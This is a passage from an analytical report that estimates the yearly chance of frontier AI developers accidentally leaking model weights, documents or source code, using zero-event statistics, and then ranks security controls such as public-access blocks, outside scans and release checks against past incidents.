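A clean record would be surprising if the yearly chance of exposure were 15%, but not if it were 2.5%. We can't use it to distinguish 1% from 0.1%.

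Statisticians usually draw the line at the rate that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time. To find it, set (1 − p)^20 equal to 0.05 and take natural logarithms of both sides:

20 × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/20, or 15% a year. The same steps give 3/n for any number of trials n, so the formula is called the rule of three. The statistician James Hanley publicised it in a 1983 paper, *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who might wrongly conclude that an operation was safe because they had not yet seen a particular complication.

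Eypasch and colleagues give the rule for n above 30, but n here is only 20. Solving the equation exactly gives 13.9% rather than the rule's 15%, a difference too small to matter here. With only the 12 firmest lab-years, the rule gives 25%.

The 15% is an upper bound. The record is serious evidence against rates above it, but we can't tell from this bound which lower rate is most likely.

### A best guess from zero events

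Dividing zero leaks by 20 lab-years gives a rate of zero, which is not credible. A Bayesian estimate avoids this by starting with a prior, which scores how plausible each possible rate seemed before the record was examined. It then multiplies each score by the chance that the rate would produce the record. The new estimate is the average of the possible rates, weighted by these products.

For a rate of r leaks per lab-year, the chance of none in 20 lab-years is e^(−20r), where e is about 2.718. The calculation is simple if the prior is proportional to r^(a − 1), with some number a that the statistician chooses. After x leaks in T lab-years, the average rate is

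(a + x) ÷ T

The prior therefore has the same effect as adding *a* leaks to the record. The British scientist Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule for choosing a prior when little is known in advance. His rule gives the same answer whether we work with the rate of events or the average time between them, and for a rate like this one it sets *a* to 0.5. With *x* = 0 and *T* = 20, the estimate is 0.5/20, or 2.5% a year.

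Under the Jeffreys prior, there is an even chance that the true rate is below about 1.1% and a 5% chance that it is above 9.6%. The small chance of high rates raises the average.

Another common prior treats all rates as equally plausible, which means a = 1. It doubles the estimate to 5%, the same as adding one imaginary leak to the record. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that priors meant to be neutral can conflict in this way, and recommends using what is known about the subject instead. The Jeffreys calculation would give 2.5% for any event that has never happened in 20 lab-years, however implausible, because the formula uses no information about how weights are stored.

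### Leaks that stay secret

Both figures assume that every leak becomes public. If only half do, 20 lab-years with no publicly known leak provide as much evidence as 10 lab-years of full observation. The upper bound then rises to 3/10, or 30%, and the Jeffreys estimate to 0.5/10, or 5%.

That half of leaks become public is also an assumption. If only one in ten did, the bound would be 1.5 leaks per developer per year, and the clean record would rule out almost nothing. The direct record is therefore most useful for ruling out frequent leaks that spread, and is poor evidence about whether someone quietly made a single copy.

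### Adding up the routes

The other method estimates how often each kind of error should lead to a leak:

expected leaks per year = sum over routes of n × p × w × (1 − c)

Here n is the number of opportunities in a year, p is the chance that an error at one of them makes something public, w is the chance that what becomes public includes complete weights, and c is the chance that the developer closes the exposure before anyone copies them.

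For storage, suppose a developer keeps complete weights in 200 places, counting checkpoints, research copies, compressed versions and partners' copies. The cloud scans imply that about 0.157% of buckets are both public and sensitive (1.48% × 10.6%). A frontier developer should have better controls than most companies, so p is a tenth of that, 0.016%. All 200 places hold complete weights, so w is 1.

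For publishing, the example assumes that the developer sends out 500 releases a year, counting software updates, web content and open models. Claude Code had two faults in 472 releases, which suggests a p of about 0.5%, or 2.5 faulty releases a year. Very few of those would contain weights, and the example assumes one in 500.

Leaked credentials are harder to include in the estimate because there is no good count of opportunities for a leak. The simplest approach is to treat the whole company as one opportunity. Wiz's results for leading AI firms imply a 19% to 41% yearly chance of a first detectable leak, so 30% is a reasonable middle value. The example assumes that one in 100 of these leaked credentials can read complete weights.

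| Route | n | p | w | c | Expected leaks per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 200 places (assumed) | 0.016% (Datadog × Cable and colleagues, with an assumed tenfold cut) | 1 (by definition) | 0.5 (assumed) | 1.6% |
| Publishing | 500 releases (assumed) | 0.5% (Claude Code, rounded up) | 0.2% (assumed) | 0.5 (assumed) | 0.25% |
| Credentials | 1 company | 30% (Wiz, with assumed lengths of history) | 1% (assumed) | 0.5 (assumed) | 0.15% |
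| Total | | | | | 2.0% |

The total of 2.0% is close to the 2.5% from the direct record, but this agreement is very weak evidence for either figure, because nobody has measured the tenfold allowance for better controls. A fivefold or twentyfold allowance would have been just as easy to defend.

### Why the storage figure could be badly wrong

Storage makes up four-fifths of the total. Its p is Datadog's share of buckets that are public multiplied by 10.6%, the share with sensitive files in a different sample, from Cable and colleagues. If Datadog's customers make buckets public mostly to serve website images, far fewer than 10.6% of their public buckets will hold sensitive files. Replacing 10.6% with the 2% that Continella and colleagues found in 2018 lowers the storage estimate from 1.6% to 0.3%.

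The multiplication has a second fault, and this one makes the estimate too low. It gives the share of all buckets that are both public and sensitive, when the useful figure is the share of sensitive buckets that are public:

P(public | sensitive) = P(public) × P(sensitive | public) ÷ P(sensitive)

The calculation in the table leaves out the final step, dividing by the share of all buckets that hold sensitive files, because nobody knows that share. If it is a fifth, the storage estimate should be five times higher, at nearly 8%.

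The example also treats a snapshot as a yearly rate, which is right only if an open bucket stays open for a year on average. If exposures are shorter, the same snapshot implies more openings per year, but strangers have less time to copy the files during each one, so the two effects partly cancel. The next table uses the decoy buckets to estimate roughly how much. It assumes that a stranger is equally likely to take the files on any day and that the average wait is 78 days, as it was among the decoys that lost files.

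| Each exposure lasts | Openings per year across 200 places | Chance that someone copies the files | Expected leaks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.6 | 9% | 14% |
| 54 days | 0.21 | 50% | 11% |
| 1 year | 0.03 | 99% | 3% |

All three results are above 1.6% because the original example assumed that exposures last a year but have an even chance of being closed in time. Those assumptions are consistent only if strangers take much longer to find a developer's storage than they took to empty the decoys. That is plausible for storage with an obscure name, since nobody took anything from decoys whose random names were never published, but less plausible for a bucket whose name includes the developer's.

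The one-week row is almost certainly too high, since the first download from any decoy came on day 27. A developer that reliably found its mistakes within a week might lose very little, however many it made. But the table shows that 1.6% is not a cautious estimate, and that much depends on the tenfold allowance.

### Which assumption matters most

Changing one input at a time shows how much the 2.0% total depends on each.

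| Input, with its value in the example | Lower risk | Total | Higher risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowance for better storage controls (tenfold) | Hundredfold | 0.6% | None | 16% |
| Places holding complete weights (200) | 50 | 0.8% | 500 | 4.3% |
| Chance of closing storage in time (0.5) | 0.9 | 0.7% | 0.25 | 2.8% |
| Chance that a faulty release contains weights (0.2%) | 0.01% | 1.7% | 1% | 3.0% |
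| Chance that a leaked key can read weights (1%) | 0.1% | 1.8% | 5% | 2.6% |
| Faults per release (0.5%) | 0.05% | 1.7% | 1.5% | 2.5% |

The allowance for better controls affects the estimate far more than any other input. Outsiders also know the least about it, because developers don't publish how often their own scans find a storage location open. The direct record provides weak evidence. Without the allowance, the total would be 16%, slightly above the rule-of-three bound. So if the other inputs are about right, frontier developers probably protect their weights better than ordinary companies protect sensitive files, but we can't tell from the record whether the factor is 3 or 300.

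The publishing inputs have little effect on the total, even though publishing errors are the ones that AI developers are known to make. A company that keeps its weights away from its publishing systems could leak drafts and code several times without much change in the risk to its weights.

Using all the lower-risk values, with a 0.9 chance of closing each kind of exposure in time, gives a leak chance of about 0.01% a year, or one leak in 9,000 developer-years. Using all the higher-risk values, with a 0.25 chance of closing each kind in time, gives 0.66 leaks per developer per year. The high case can't be right, because it implies 13 leaks among five developers in four years, and even if half of them had stayed secret, six or seven would have become public.

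The high case fails because it combines pessimistic guesses. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes the same problem with the rule of three, where combining bounds makes the result more pessimistic than the intended 5%. For example, each of the five developers has gone four years without a leak, so the rule gives each a bound of 3/4 of a leak a year, which adds up to 3.75 for the group. But the group as a whole has also gone four years without a leak, so its own bound is 3/4, and adding the separate bounds overstates the risk fivefold.

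### Combining the two estimates

The route estimate can replace the Jeffreys prior, so that knowledge about storage and releases goes into the calculation before the clean record does. Let m be the average rate that the route estimate suggests. Keeping the half-event from the Jeffreys prior makes the starting point suitably vague, and the combined estimate is then

0.5 ÷ (0.5/m + T)

where T is the number of lab-years in which a leak would have become known. For m = 2%, 0.5/m is 25, as if the route estimate were worth 25 lab-years of evidence. That is a choice rather than a measurement, but a moderate one.

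| Route estimate | Combined, if every leak becomes known (T = 20) | Combined, if half do (T = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.19% | 0.19% |
| 2% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 2.0% | 3.3% |

The clean record sharply lowers a high estimate. Someone who thinks 2.0% is far too low, because storage names leak or because sensitive buckets are rare, should still end up at only 2% or 3% after taking the record into account. The record barely changes a low estimate, so someone who thinks 2.0% is ten times too high can keep an estimate of about 0.2%.

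A reasonable estimate is therefore a little over 1% per developer per year. If half of leaks become known, this method gives a 5% chance that the true rate is above about 5.5%, and the rate could easily be as low as 0.1%.

If five developers each have a yearly leak rate of r, and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one leak among them in a year is 1 − e^(−5r). That chance is 5% to 7% at the working figure of 1.1% to 1.4%, 9% at the uncombined route estimate of 2.0%, 12% at the Jeffreys estimate of 2.5%, and 53% at the upper bound of 15%. Over five years, the working figure gives a roughly 24% to 30% chance that at least one of the five leaks a model this way.

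Leaks at different developers may not be independent, since developers share cloud companies and software. A fault in a common tool could expose several developers' weights at once. If each developer's yearly chance of a leak stays the same, shared faults make a year with no leaks more likely, but when leaks do occur, they affect more developers on average.

### Documents and source code

The same 20 lab-years contain three clear exposures of internal documents or source code: the source code of an early version of Claude Code in February 2025, and both the Mythos draft and the source code of Claude Code 2.1.88 in March 2026. Three events in 20 lab-years is 15% per lab-year, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 44%. The Jeffreys estimate is 3.5/20, or 17.5%, seven times the 2.5% that the same method gives for weights. Counting Google's early model card for Gemini 3 Pro would raise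 the Jeffreys estimate to 22.5%.

If five developers each have a 15% chance of such an exposure in a year, the chance of at least one is about 53%. The true figure is probably higher because some exposures go unnoticed.

All three events were at Anthropic. If the five developers had equal rates and the events were unrelated, the chance of all three happening at the same company would be 4%. Anthropic may have been more careless, or outsiders may have looked harder at it. The two exposures in March came from different systems, but both happened while Anthropic was preparing products for release, so they may not be fully independent.

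Other companies' histories suggest that the problem is general. Fortune (2026) reports that Apple revealed upcoming iPhone names through a file on its own website in 2018, hours before the launch, and that Google has exposed internal documentation at public addresses. If any of the Google cases happened after 2022, the count of three events is too low. However, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it was introducing measures to prevent another packaging leak, so its rate may have fallen.

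Dangerous documentation needs a separate estimate because none of the three exposures is known to have included any. To estimate a share, the Jeffreys method adds half an event to the count and one to the total, so zero out of three becomes 0.5/4, or 12.5%. Multiplying this by 17.5% gives about 2.2% per developer per year.

| What leaks | Known events in 20 lab-years | Estimate per developer per year |
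|---|---|---|
| Internal documents or source code | 3 | 17.5% |
| Dangerous documentation | 0 | about 2.2% |
| Complete weights of a closed frontier model | 0 | 1.1% to 1.4% |

The difference between the last two rows is much smaller than the uncertainty in either. Dangerous documents are still the more likely of the two to leak, because they are small and widely circulated.

### What forecasters have predicted

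There seems to be no published forecast of accidental weight exposure. The nearest ones mix it with theft or leave it out.

The best match is a question about OPT-175B, a large language model that Meta shared with approved researchers. In *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022), Metaculus asked whether a leak or hack would make the weights public by the start of 2023. The median of 57 forecasters was 1% and the mean was 3.4%, over a period of about eight months. The median is equivalent to roughly 1.5% a year, which is close to the combined estimate above, but it covers one model rather than a whole developer. The weights did not leak by the deadline. However, someone leaked LLaMA, which Meta had shared in much the same way, about two months after the question closed, so the outcome doesn't do much to support the 1% forecast.

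Traders have since given much higher odds for theft. In May 2026, a prediction market that Mantic follows gave a 41% chance that one of four named developers would announce before 2027 that its weights had been stolen in a cyberattack, though one trader put the chance at 18%. The record contained no confirmed theft either, so the Jeffreys rate of 2.5% per lab-year would give about 6% for four developers over the rest of that year, or about 2.4 lab-years. Traders may reasonably have expected AI-assisted attacks to become more common, but a 41% chance would require a very large increase in thefts, and the developer would also have to announce the theft.

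Other work is less directly relevant. Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* includes a question on whether any frontier developer's weights will be stolen or leaked before 2030, but it had attracted only six forecasters. AI 2027's *Security Forecast* uses RAND's classes of attacker to rate developers by whether they could withstand a deliberate attempt to steal the weights in under two months. For its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* survey in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about losses from cybercrime, authoritarian backsliding and government restrictions on model releases, among other risks. A question about honest mistakes at AI developers would be easy to add to a similar survey.

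### Whether such numbers give false precision

A sceptic could fairly object that figures like 1.1% look like measurements, although most of the inputs are guesses. Changing one guess moves the total from 0.6% to 16%. On this view, it would be more honest to say only that the risk is low but uncertain.

The objection to the decimals is correct. The estimates are too imprecise for a difference between 1.1% and 1.4% to justify preferring one developer to another, or for the agreement between 2.0% and 2.5% to count as confirmation. They support only the rougher claim that the yearly chance per developer is probably closer to 1% than to 0.01% or 10%, and even that could be wrong.

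But calling the chance "low" relies on the same guesses and doesn't let anyone check them. One reader may take it to mean one in 50 and another one in a million, which call for very different amounts of effort. With the formula written out, an engineer at a frontier developer could replace the 200 places and the tenfold allowance with real figures in an afternoon, and get a much better answer than any outsider can.

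Quoting only the upper bound as a precaution would also be misleading. The bound for weights, which have no known leaks, is 3/20, the same as the observed rate for documents and source code, which have three. A developer comparing the two would conclude that its weights leak as often as its documents and code, and might spend its security budget accordingly. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious bounds can backfire in this way when people use them in later decisions, and argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative".

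## Which default settings and release checks would help most

A developer can lower every factor in the estimate of 2.0% a year for this route. Safer default settings make it less likely that an error makes anything public. Checks before a release make it less likely that the files include weights. Scanning for exposed files and rehearsing how to withdraw them reduce the time strangers have to copy any exposed weights.

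### Why operators get settings wrong

*Investigating System Operators' Perspective on Security Misconfigurations* (Dietrich, Krombholz and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 221 current and former system operators. About 77% said they had made a security misconfiguration, and 31% said that at least one had led to an incident. When given a list of specific mistakes, such as faulty permissions or weak passwords, 89% admitted to at least one.

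The operators surveyed most often said that lack of knowledge had contributed to the misconfigurations they had come across (79%), followed by one person having sole responsibility (77%), lack of experience (76%) and weak quality checks (73%). Among causes in the software, they most often named the use of default settings. These are opinions, so they don't show how many mistakes each cause produces. But an engineer at an AI developer who sets up storage alone and in a hurry is in much the same position as these operators.

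*From Paranoia to Compliance* (2025) examined 316 questions that operators posted on Stack Exchange about securing their systems. Many operators were struggling with access control. The study recommends that software come with secure default settings, so that operators have less to get right.

Dietrich and colleagues also recommend reviewing mistakes without assigning blame, which could shorten exposures by encouraging engineers to report them sooner. The engineer who uploads the wrong folder is often the first to know, and may be able to alert the developer before a scanner does. *MORPHEUS* (2025), a review of human factors in security, cites a study in which shame affected people's willingness to disclose errors.

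### What happened when other software changed its defaults

*No Keys to the Kingdom Required* (Karl, Musch and colleagues, 2022) reports a June 2021 scan of the internet for 18 programs that can give whoever reaches them control of a server. The scan found 2.5 million copies, of which 4,221 required no login. The share that required no login varied greatly with the default setting.

| Type of program | No login, where the default is open | No login, where the default is closed |
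|---|---|---|
| Managers of server clusters | Docker 73.6%, Hadoop 60.2%, Nomad 59.2% | Consul 2.0%, Kubernetes 0.1% |
| Notebooks for running code | Zeppelin 7.9%, Polynote 100% (of only 8) | JupyterLab 3.9%, Jupyter Notebook 3.3% |
| Tools that build software | GoCD 6.1% | Jenkins 3.3% |

Closed defaults are associated with a difference in exposure of roughly thirtyfold or more among cluster managers, but only twofold among build tools and the larger notebook programs. Part of the gap among cluster managers may come from who puts them online, because the scan covered only servers reachable from the internet and a careful owner would rarely leave Docker's control interface there at all.

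Warnings seem to be a poor substitute for a safe default. Nomad's makers warned prominently that it was not secure by default, while Hadoop's makers gave no such warning, yet Nomad servers visible on the internet lacked a login about as often as Hadoop servers did. Karl and colleagues call the evidence on warnings inconclusive, because owners who heeded one may have kept their servers off the internet, and the scan would have missed those servers.

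Jupyter Notebook began requiring a password by default in December 2016. Karl and colleagues conclude that the change was "effective, but slow", and say that the fewer than 5% of notebook servers running very old versions account for 80% of the unprotected ones. They also write that most of the insecure notebooks ran releases from shortly after the change. Both claims can be true only if "very old" includes those releases, in which case many owners must have removed the password themselves. A popular answer on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, explained how.

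Early versions of the database program MongoDB accepted connections from any computer and didn't require a password. According to *It's the Data, Stupid!* by Shodan, a search engine for devices on the internet, a user raised the problem in February 2012 and the default took a little over two years to change. In February 2015, three students in Germany found 39,890 open MongoDB databases (*Cybersecurity students discover security gaps in 39,890 online databases*, 2015). Shodan still counted nearly 30,000 that July.

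By December 2015 the number had risen to at least 35,000. Shodan's *It's Still the Data, Stupid!* notes that the most common version among them was released after the safe default was introduced, and infers that many people were changing the setting back. But some of these owners may have changed nothing and installed a package that lacked the safe default. According to MongoDB's documentation, only the official packages for two families of Linux had it from version 2.6 to 3.4. Version 3.6, released in late 2017, closed network access by default in every package.

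In January 2026 Morag, in *MongoDB Ransom Isn't Back*, counted about 3,100 fully open databases among more than 200,000 visible MongoDB servers. That is less than a tenth of the number in 2015, but the default can't explain the whole drop. DBTA's *No Need to Feel Insecure with MongoDB* reports that criminals attacked at least 30,000 databases within a week in January 2017, erasing the contents and demanding a ransom. Those attacks gave owners a strong reason to add a password, whatever the default.

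Newer AI software has repeated the mistake. *Exposed by Design* (2026) studied internet-facing servers that use the Model Context Protocol, the standard for connecting AI models to tools, and found that 91.8% had no authentication. It traces this to a one-line setup command that creates an open server. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) puts unauthenticated exposure at 6.8% across the wider ecosystem and also calls safer defaults the easiest remedy.

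### Settings that keep files private

Tafani-Dereeper explains in *Key learnings from the 2024 State of Cloud Security study* that Google Cloud customers can block public access across a whole organisation. AWS customers can do so across an account, for both existing and new buckets. AWS's *ACCT.08* recommends the account-wide setting to anyone who doesn't need public buckets now or in the future. AI developers need some public files, so they should keep these in an account that holds nothing else.

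Developers should also set their alerts to treat public read access to model weights as more serious than public write access, because they can't recall a copy. AWS's checking tool does the reverse, giving a yellow warning when strangers can list or read a bucket and a red one when they can upload or delete files.

Blocking public access doesn't disable a sharing link that contains its own key, such as the one Microsoft's researchers published. Links to private files should therefore open a single folder, allow only reading and expire within hours or days, and the storage system should refuse to create any other kind. If files for permanent download are in the separate public account, their links don't need a key, and a forgotten link can expose only what the developer has already published.

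A similar limit would help with leaked credentials. Tafani-Dereeper recommends replacing keys that never expire with temporary ones, which cloud services can issue to programs automatically. If an engineer pastes a temporary key into public code, it soon expires. A stranger who found it immediately might still have time to copy a model, so keys that can read weights should also work only from the developer's own network.

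The safest setting for new repositories is one like Hugging Face's "private only", which leaves publication to administrators. A content management system (CMS) should keep new files private until someone marks them public, and it should refuse requests from strangers for anything the website doesn't display. These CMS protections do little to protect weights, but they are important for dangerous documentation.

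### Checks on what a release contains

A developer can control what goes into a software package by listing either the files to exclude or the files to include. Listing the files to include is safer because people often forget to update these lists. If a new type of file is missing from an exclusion list, it becomes public and nothing seems wrong. Leaving it off an inclusion list may instead break the program, which an engineer soon notices.

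InfoQ suggests a list of what may go into a package as one way to prevent leaks like Claude Code's. The list has to specify file types as well as folders, since otherwise a source map in a permitted folder would be published with the program. InfoQ also recommends a command that shows what a package will contain before anyone publishes it.

Inspecting the finished package matters because builds create files that nobody wrote. *Revisiting Third-Party Library Detection* (2025) searched open-source Android projects for leaked secrets and found cloud keys disproportionately in automatically generated files. The paper also suggests that some of the largest leaks came from bundles or logs that developers had packaged by accident. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) cites a scan of about 5 million web applications that found about 42,000 exposed tokens in the code sent to visitors' browsers.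 At most about 1 application in 120 was affected, but the owners' checks on the source, if they made any, had failed to keep these tokens out.

Human reviewers can miss secrets in code changes. *What are the Practices for Secret Management in Software Artifacts?* (2022) explains that if a programmer adds a secret in one commit and deletes it in the next, a reviewer who compares only the code before and after both commits sees no change, but the secret remains in the history. The paper recommends automatic scans that stop the build when they find a secret, and advises programmers to avoid commands that add every file in a folder.

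Weights are easier to recognise than passwords because they usually come in a few well-known file formats and are much larger than source code or web pages. A publishing system could refuse any file in those formats, and any file above, say, 1 gigabyte. This check would work much better against accidents than against theft, because a thief could rename or split the file, while someone who uploads weights by mistake has no reason to disguise them.

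A release of an open model has to contain weights, so it needs a different check. The developer can list a fingerprint for each approved file, a short code that changes whenever the file's contents do, and have the system reject any file whose fingerprint isn't on the list. An engineer who selected the parent folder by mistake would then get an error message instead of publishing its contents.

If releases are published from a separate account that can't read private weights, a wrong folder name won't expose them, even if the other checks fail. Someone still has to move the approved files into that account, and that step is the natural place to require a second person's approval. TU Delft's *Simple human errors often cause cyber security breaches* lists checks by a second person among the three most important remedies from the operator survey, along with blameless reviews and clear responsibility.

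### Finding an exposure and closing it

Owners often fail to notice an exposure on their own. Karl and colleagues rechecked the 4,221 unprotected servers they had found every three hours for four weeks, and more than half were still open at the end. Only 139 had become secure while staying online. Nearly all the others that were no longer open had gone offline or behind a firewall.

A developer can check for open storage from outside its own systems. Because it knows the names of its buckets, it can run a program with no login that requests a file from each one every day and raises an alarm if any request succeeds. This is much easier than guessing names, and it tests what strangers can get rather than what the settings are supposed to allow.

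Buying a general security scanner isn't enough. Karl and colleagues tried two leading commercial scanners on decoy servers running all 18 programs. One detected only five of the 18 problems, and the other only three. One scan took so long that attackers broke into several of the servers before it finished. Attackers first broke into the Hadoop decoy less than an hour after the experiment began, much sooner than anyone copied files from the decoy buckets described earlier.

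Rehearsed withdrawal means practising how to close an exposure before one happens. A stranger can copy a model within hours, so the person on duty needs authority to cut off access at night without waiting for a meeting. The drill should include revoking keys and removing old versions, which Anthropic's first fix for its website drafts missed.

Withdrawing files achieves little once copies have spread, as they did with Claude Code's source. Rehearsing a withdrawal is therefore most useful for cases where the developer finds the mistake before anyone else does.

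### The controls applied to the estimate

The 2.0% total consists of 1.6% from storage, 0.25% from publishing and 0.15% from credentials. To apply the controls, we split the storage figure into 1.2 points from the developer's own storage becoming public, 0.2 from sharing links that grant too much access, and 0.2 from copies held by partners. This split is a guess, because nobody has counted such links or partners' mistakes.

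The effects in the next table are also assumptions. The 90% (tenfold) reduction for the organisation-wide block falls between the twofold and thirtyfold differences that Karl and colleagues found, and is similar to the fall in open MongoDB databases. Each row shows what would happen if the developer added only that control.

| Control | Assumed effect | Fall in expected leaks per year, in percentage points | Cost to researchers |
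|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation-wide block on public access | Prevents 90% of leaks from the developer's own public storage | 1.1 | Low, once public files have their own account |
| Daily scan from outside | Raises the chance of closing the developer's own storage in time from 0.5 to 0.9 | 1.0 | Almost none |
| Rehearsed withdrawal | Raises the chance of closing any exposure in time from 0.5 to 0.55 | 0.2 | A few hours a year |
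| Permitted-file list, package inspection and a block on weight files | Catches 70% of releases that contain private weights | 0.2 | Low |
| Separate publishing account | Prevents 90% of such releases | 0.2 | Moderate, since staff must transfer files |
| Sharing links that expire and open one folder | Prevents 80% of leaks through links | 0.2 | Moderate, since outside partners need new links |
| Approval by a second person | Catches half of releases that contain private weights | 0.1 | High if it covers every release |
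| Temporary credentials | Prevents 80% of leaks through keys | 0.1 | Moderate while engineers adapt their programs |
| New repositories private | Prevents 80% of the publishing leaks that start with a new public repository, assumed to be a fifth of them | Less than 0.1 | Low |
| CMS that publishes only marked files | None, because weights aren't there | 0 | Low |

The block and the daily scan would help far more than the other measures and are among the cheapest. The inputs are too rough for differences of 0.1 points lower in the table to matter. Cutting the number of places that hold complete weights from 200 to 50 would remove 1.2 points, slightly more than the block. But researchers would then have to share copies or wait for them, so it makes sense to delete forgotten copies first.

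The two leading controls overlap. If the block prevents 90% of leaks from the developer's own storage, as assumed, only 0.12 points of that risk remain, and the scan can remove only about 0.1 of those. The scan is still worth having because the 90% figure might be wrong. If the block prevents only half of these leaks, as the figures for notebooks and build tools suggest, it removes 0.6 points and leaves much more for the scan to catch. A weaker scan that detects only 5 in 18 exposures, like the better of the commercial products, would remove only about 0.3 points by itself.

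The block adds nothing for a developer that already has it on every account. Frontier developers very likely use it widely, and the estimate's tenfold allowance for better controls may already include some of the block's effect. Their first job is probably to find accounts without the block, and the scan would help with that too.

Combining the block, the daily scan, the separate publishing account, the narrower links and the temporary credentials reduces the total risk from 2.0% to about 0.3%. The same proportional reduction would lower the working estimate from 1.1–1.4% to roughly 0.2%. Nearly two-thirds of the remaining risk comes from partners' copies, which none of these controls cover. If contracts also required partners to use the block and the scan, the total would fall from 0.3% to a little over 0.1%.

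The order is very different for internal documents and source code, which had an estimated exposure rate of 17.5% per developer per year. All three known cases came through a CMS or a software package. If better CMS settings and package inspection each prevented 80% of the exposures in their own area, the rate would fall to about 3.5%. These two measures are the best starting point for a developer worried mainly about dangerous documentation.

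### Past incidents

The next table applies the controls to real cases. Several of the controls are responses to these same mistakes, which makes the test too easy, so the table is more useful for showing which controls would have failed.

| Incident | What would probably have prevented it | What would not have |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's download link, 2020–2023 | A link to one folder, or a separate account for public files | A block on public access, because the account was private |
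| LLaMA and miqu, 2023 and 2024 | None of these controls | All of them, because people deliberately shared the files |
| Hugging Face tokens, 2023 | Tokens that expire or can't read private models | Private repositories, because the tokens opened them |
| WizardLM-2, 2024 | An upload system that requires a test result and a second person's approval | A permitted-file list, because these were the intended files |
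| DeepSeek's database, 2025 | A database that requires a login by default | Package inspection |
| Nvidia's parent directory, 2025 | A list of approved files | A size limit, because model uploads are always large |
| Anthropic's website drafts, 2026 | A CMS closed to requests from strangers | A block on public buckets |
| Claude Code's source map, 2026 | Inspection of the finished package | A block on public buckets |
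| CISA's keys on GitHub, 2026 | Temporary keys | GitHub's upload check, because the contractor switched it off |
| 302.ai's files, 2026 | An account-wide block on public access | A limit on file size, because most of the files were small |

No single control appears in more than a few rows. The organisation-wide block ranks first for weights, but the exposure at 302.ai is the only one it would clearly have prevented. This doesn't make the ranking wrong, since it depends on where weights are stored and most of these cases didn't involve closed weights. But it is a reason to use more than the first control.

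An outside scan of websites and public code, as well as storage buckets, would have shortened more of the exposures than any other measure. It could have found DeepSeek's database, Anthropic's drafts, 302.ai's files and CISA's keys. Someone also has to act on the results. Microsoft's own scan found the dangerous link, but the finding was dismissed as a false alarm.

An expiry date alone would not have prevented Microsoft's exposure, because someone extended the link. The limit has to be one that the person creating the link can't override.

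Making new files private by default might not have been enough to protect Anthropic's drafts. It would have been enough if Fortune's account of the settings is right, but if iter.ca's account is right, only refusing requests from strangers would have kept the Mythos article private.

### How these controls can fail

Vendors' new defaults usually don't change existing systems. Karl and colleagues still found hundreds of open notebook servers more than four years after Jupyter Notebook added its password. Waiting for safer defaults would therefore do little for old storage, but an organisation-wide block would cover it too. Turning on the block can break websites that rely on public buckets, so the developer has to find and move those files first. Delaying that work would leave the oldest storage, which people are most likely to have forgotten, unprotected.

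People also opt out of safe settings. Morag found 763 ready-made software packages on the sharing site Docker Hub that set MongoDB to accept connections from anywhere. Two had more than 15,000 downloads each. Anyone who used one and opened its port to the internet would have undone MongoDB's safe default, perhaps without knowing it existed. A complaint filed with MongoDB pointed out that its own release notes explained how to allow network connections again without first telling users to turn on security.

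Experienced staff may be the most inclined to work around a safeguard. Dietrich and colleagues asked operators whether they trusted all their tools, on a scale from −2 to 2. Those with less than a year's experience averaged 0.4, while those with more than 20 years averaged −1.0. The most experienced people also tend to have the permissions needed to turn safeguards off. Requiring a second administrator to remove a block would help. An easy, approved way to publish files would also help, since people are less likely to bypass a system that lets them do their work.

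Approval by a second person can become routine. In the estimate's example, a developer makes 500 releases a year and 1 in 200 is faulty. Only 1 in 500 of the faulty releases contains weights, so a reviewer would see one about once in 200 years. People don't stay alert for something that rare, whereas an automatic check examines every release the same way. Automatic checks should therefore do the searching, and people should approve only rare and serious steps, such as publishing a model or removing a block on public access.

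Automatic checks have a similar problem if they raise too many false alarms. *Same Name, Different Server* found that a raw scan overstated one type of flaw by a factor of six, so about five in six of those warnings were wrong. An engineer who sees that many false warnings may well dismiss a real one. A rule against files in weight formats should cause far fewer false alarms than a search for passwords, because few other files look like weights.

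Several operators surveyed by Dietrich and colleagues said that companies planned security changes after a mistake but never made them, or later reversed them. Anthropic's two source-map leaks, about a year apart, fit that pattern, although the company hasn't said what it changed after the first. A daily outside scan offers some protection against such reversals because it would reveal a public bucket soon after someone removed the block.

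Time spent preventing errors could instead go towards stopping thieves, who may well be the greater danger. The leading controls largely serve both purposes, because thieves also look for open storage, broad links and keys that never expire. Requiring approval for every software update is harder to justify. At 15 minutes each, 500 approvals would take 125 hours a year and save perhaps 0.1 points. Security staff could probably use those hours better elsewhere.

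The outside scan could help a thief, because it needs a list of every place where the developer keeps weights. The developer should store that list as carefully as the weights, and the scanning program should have no permission to read the weights.
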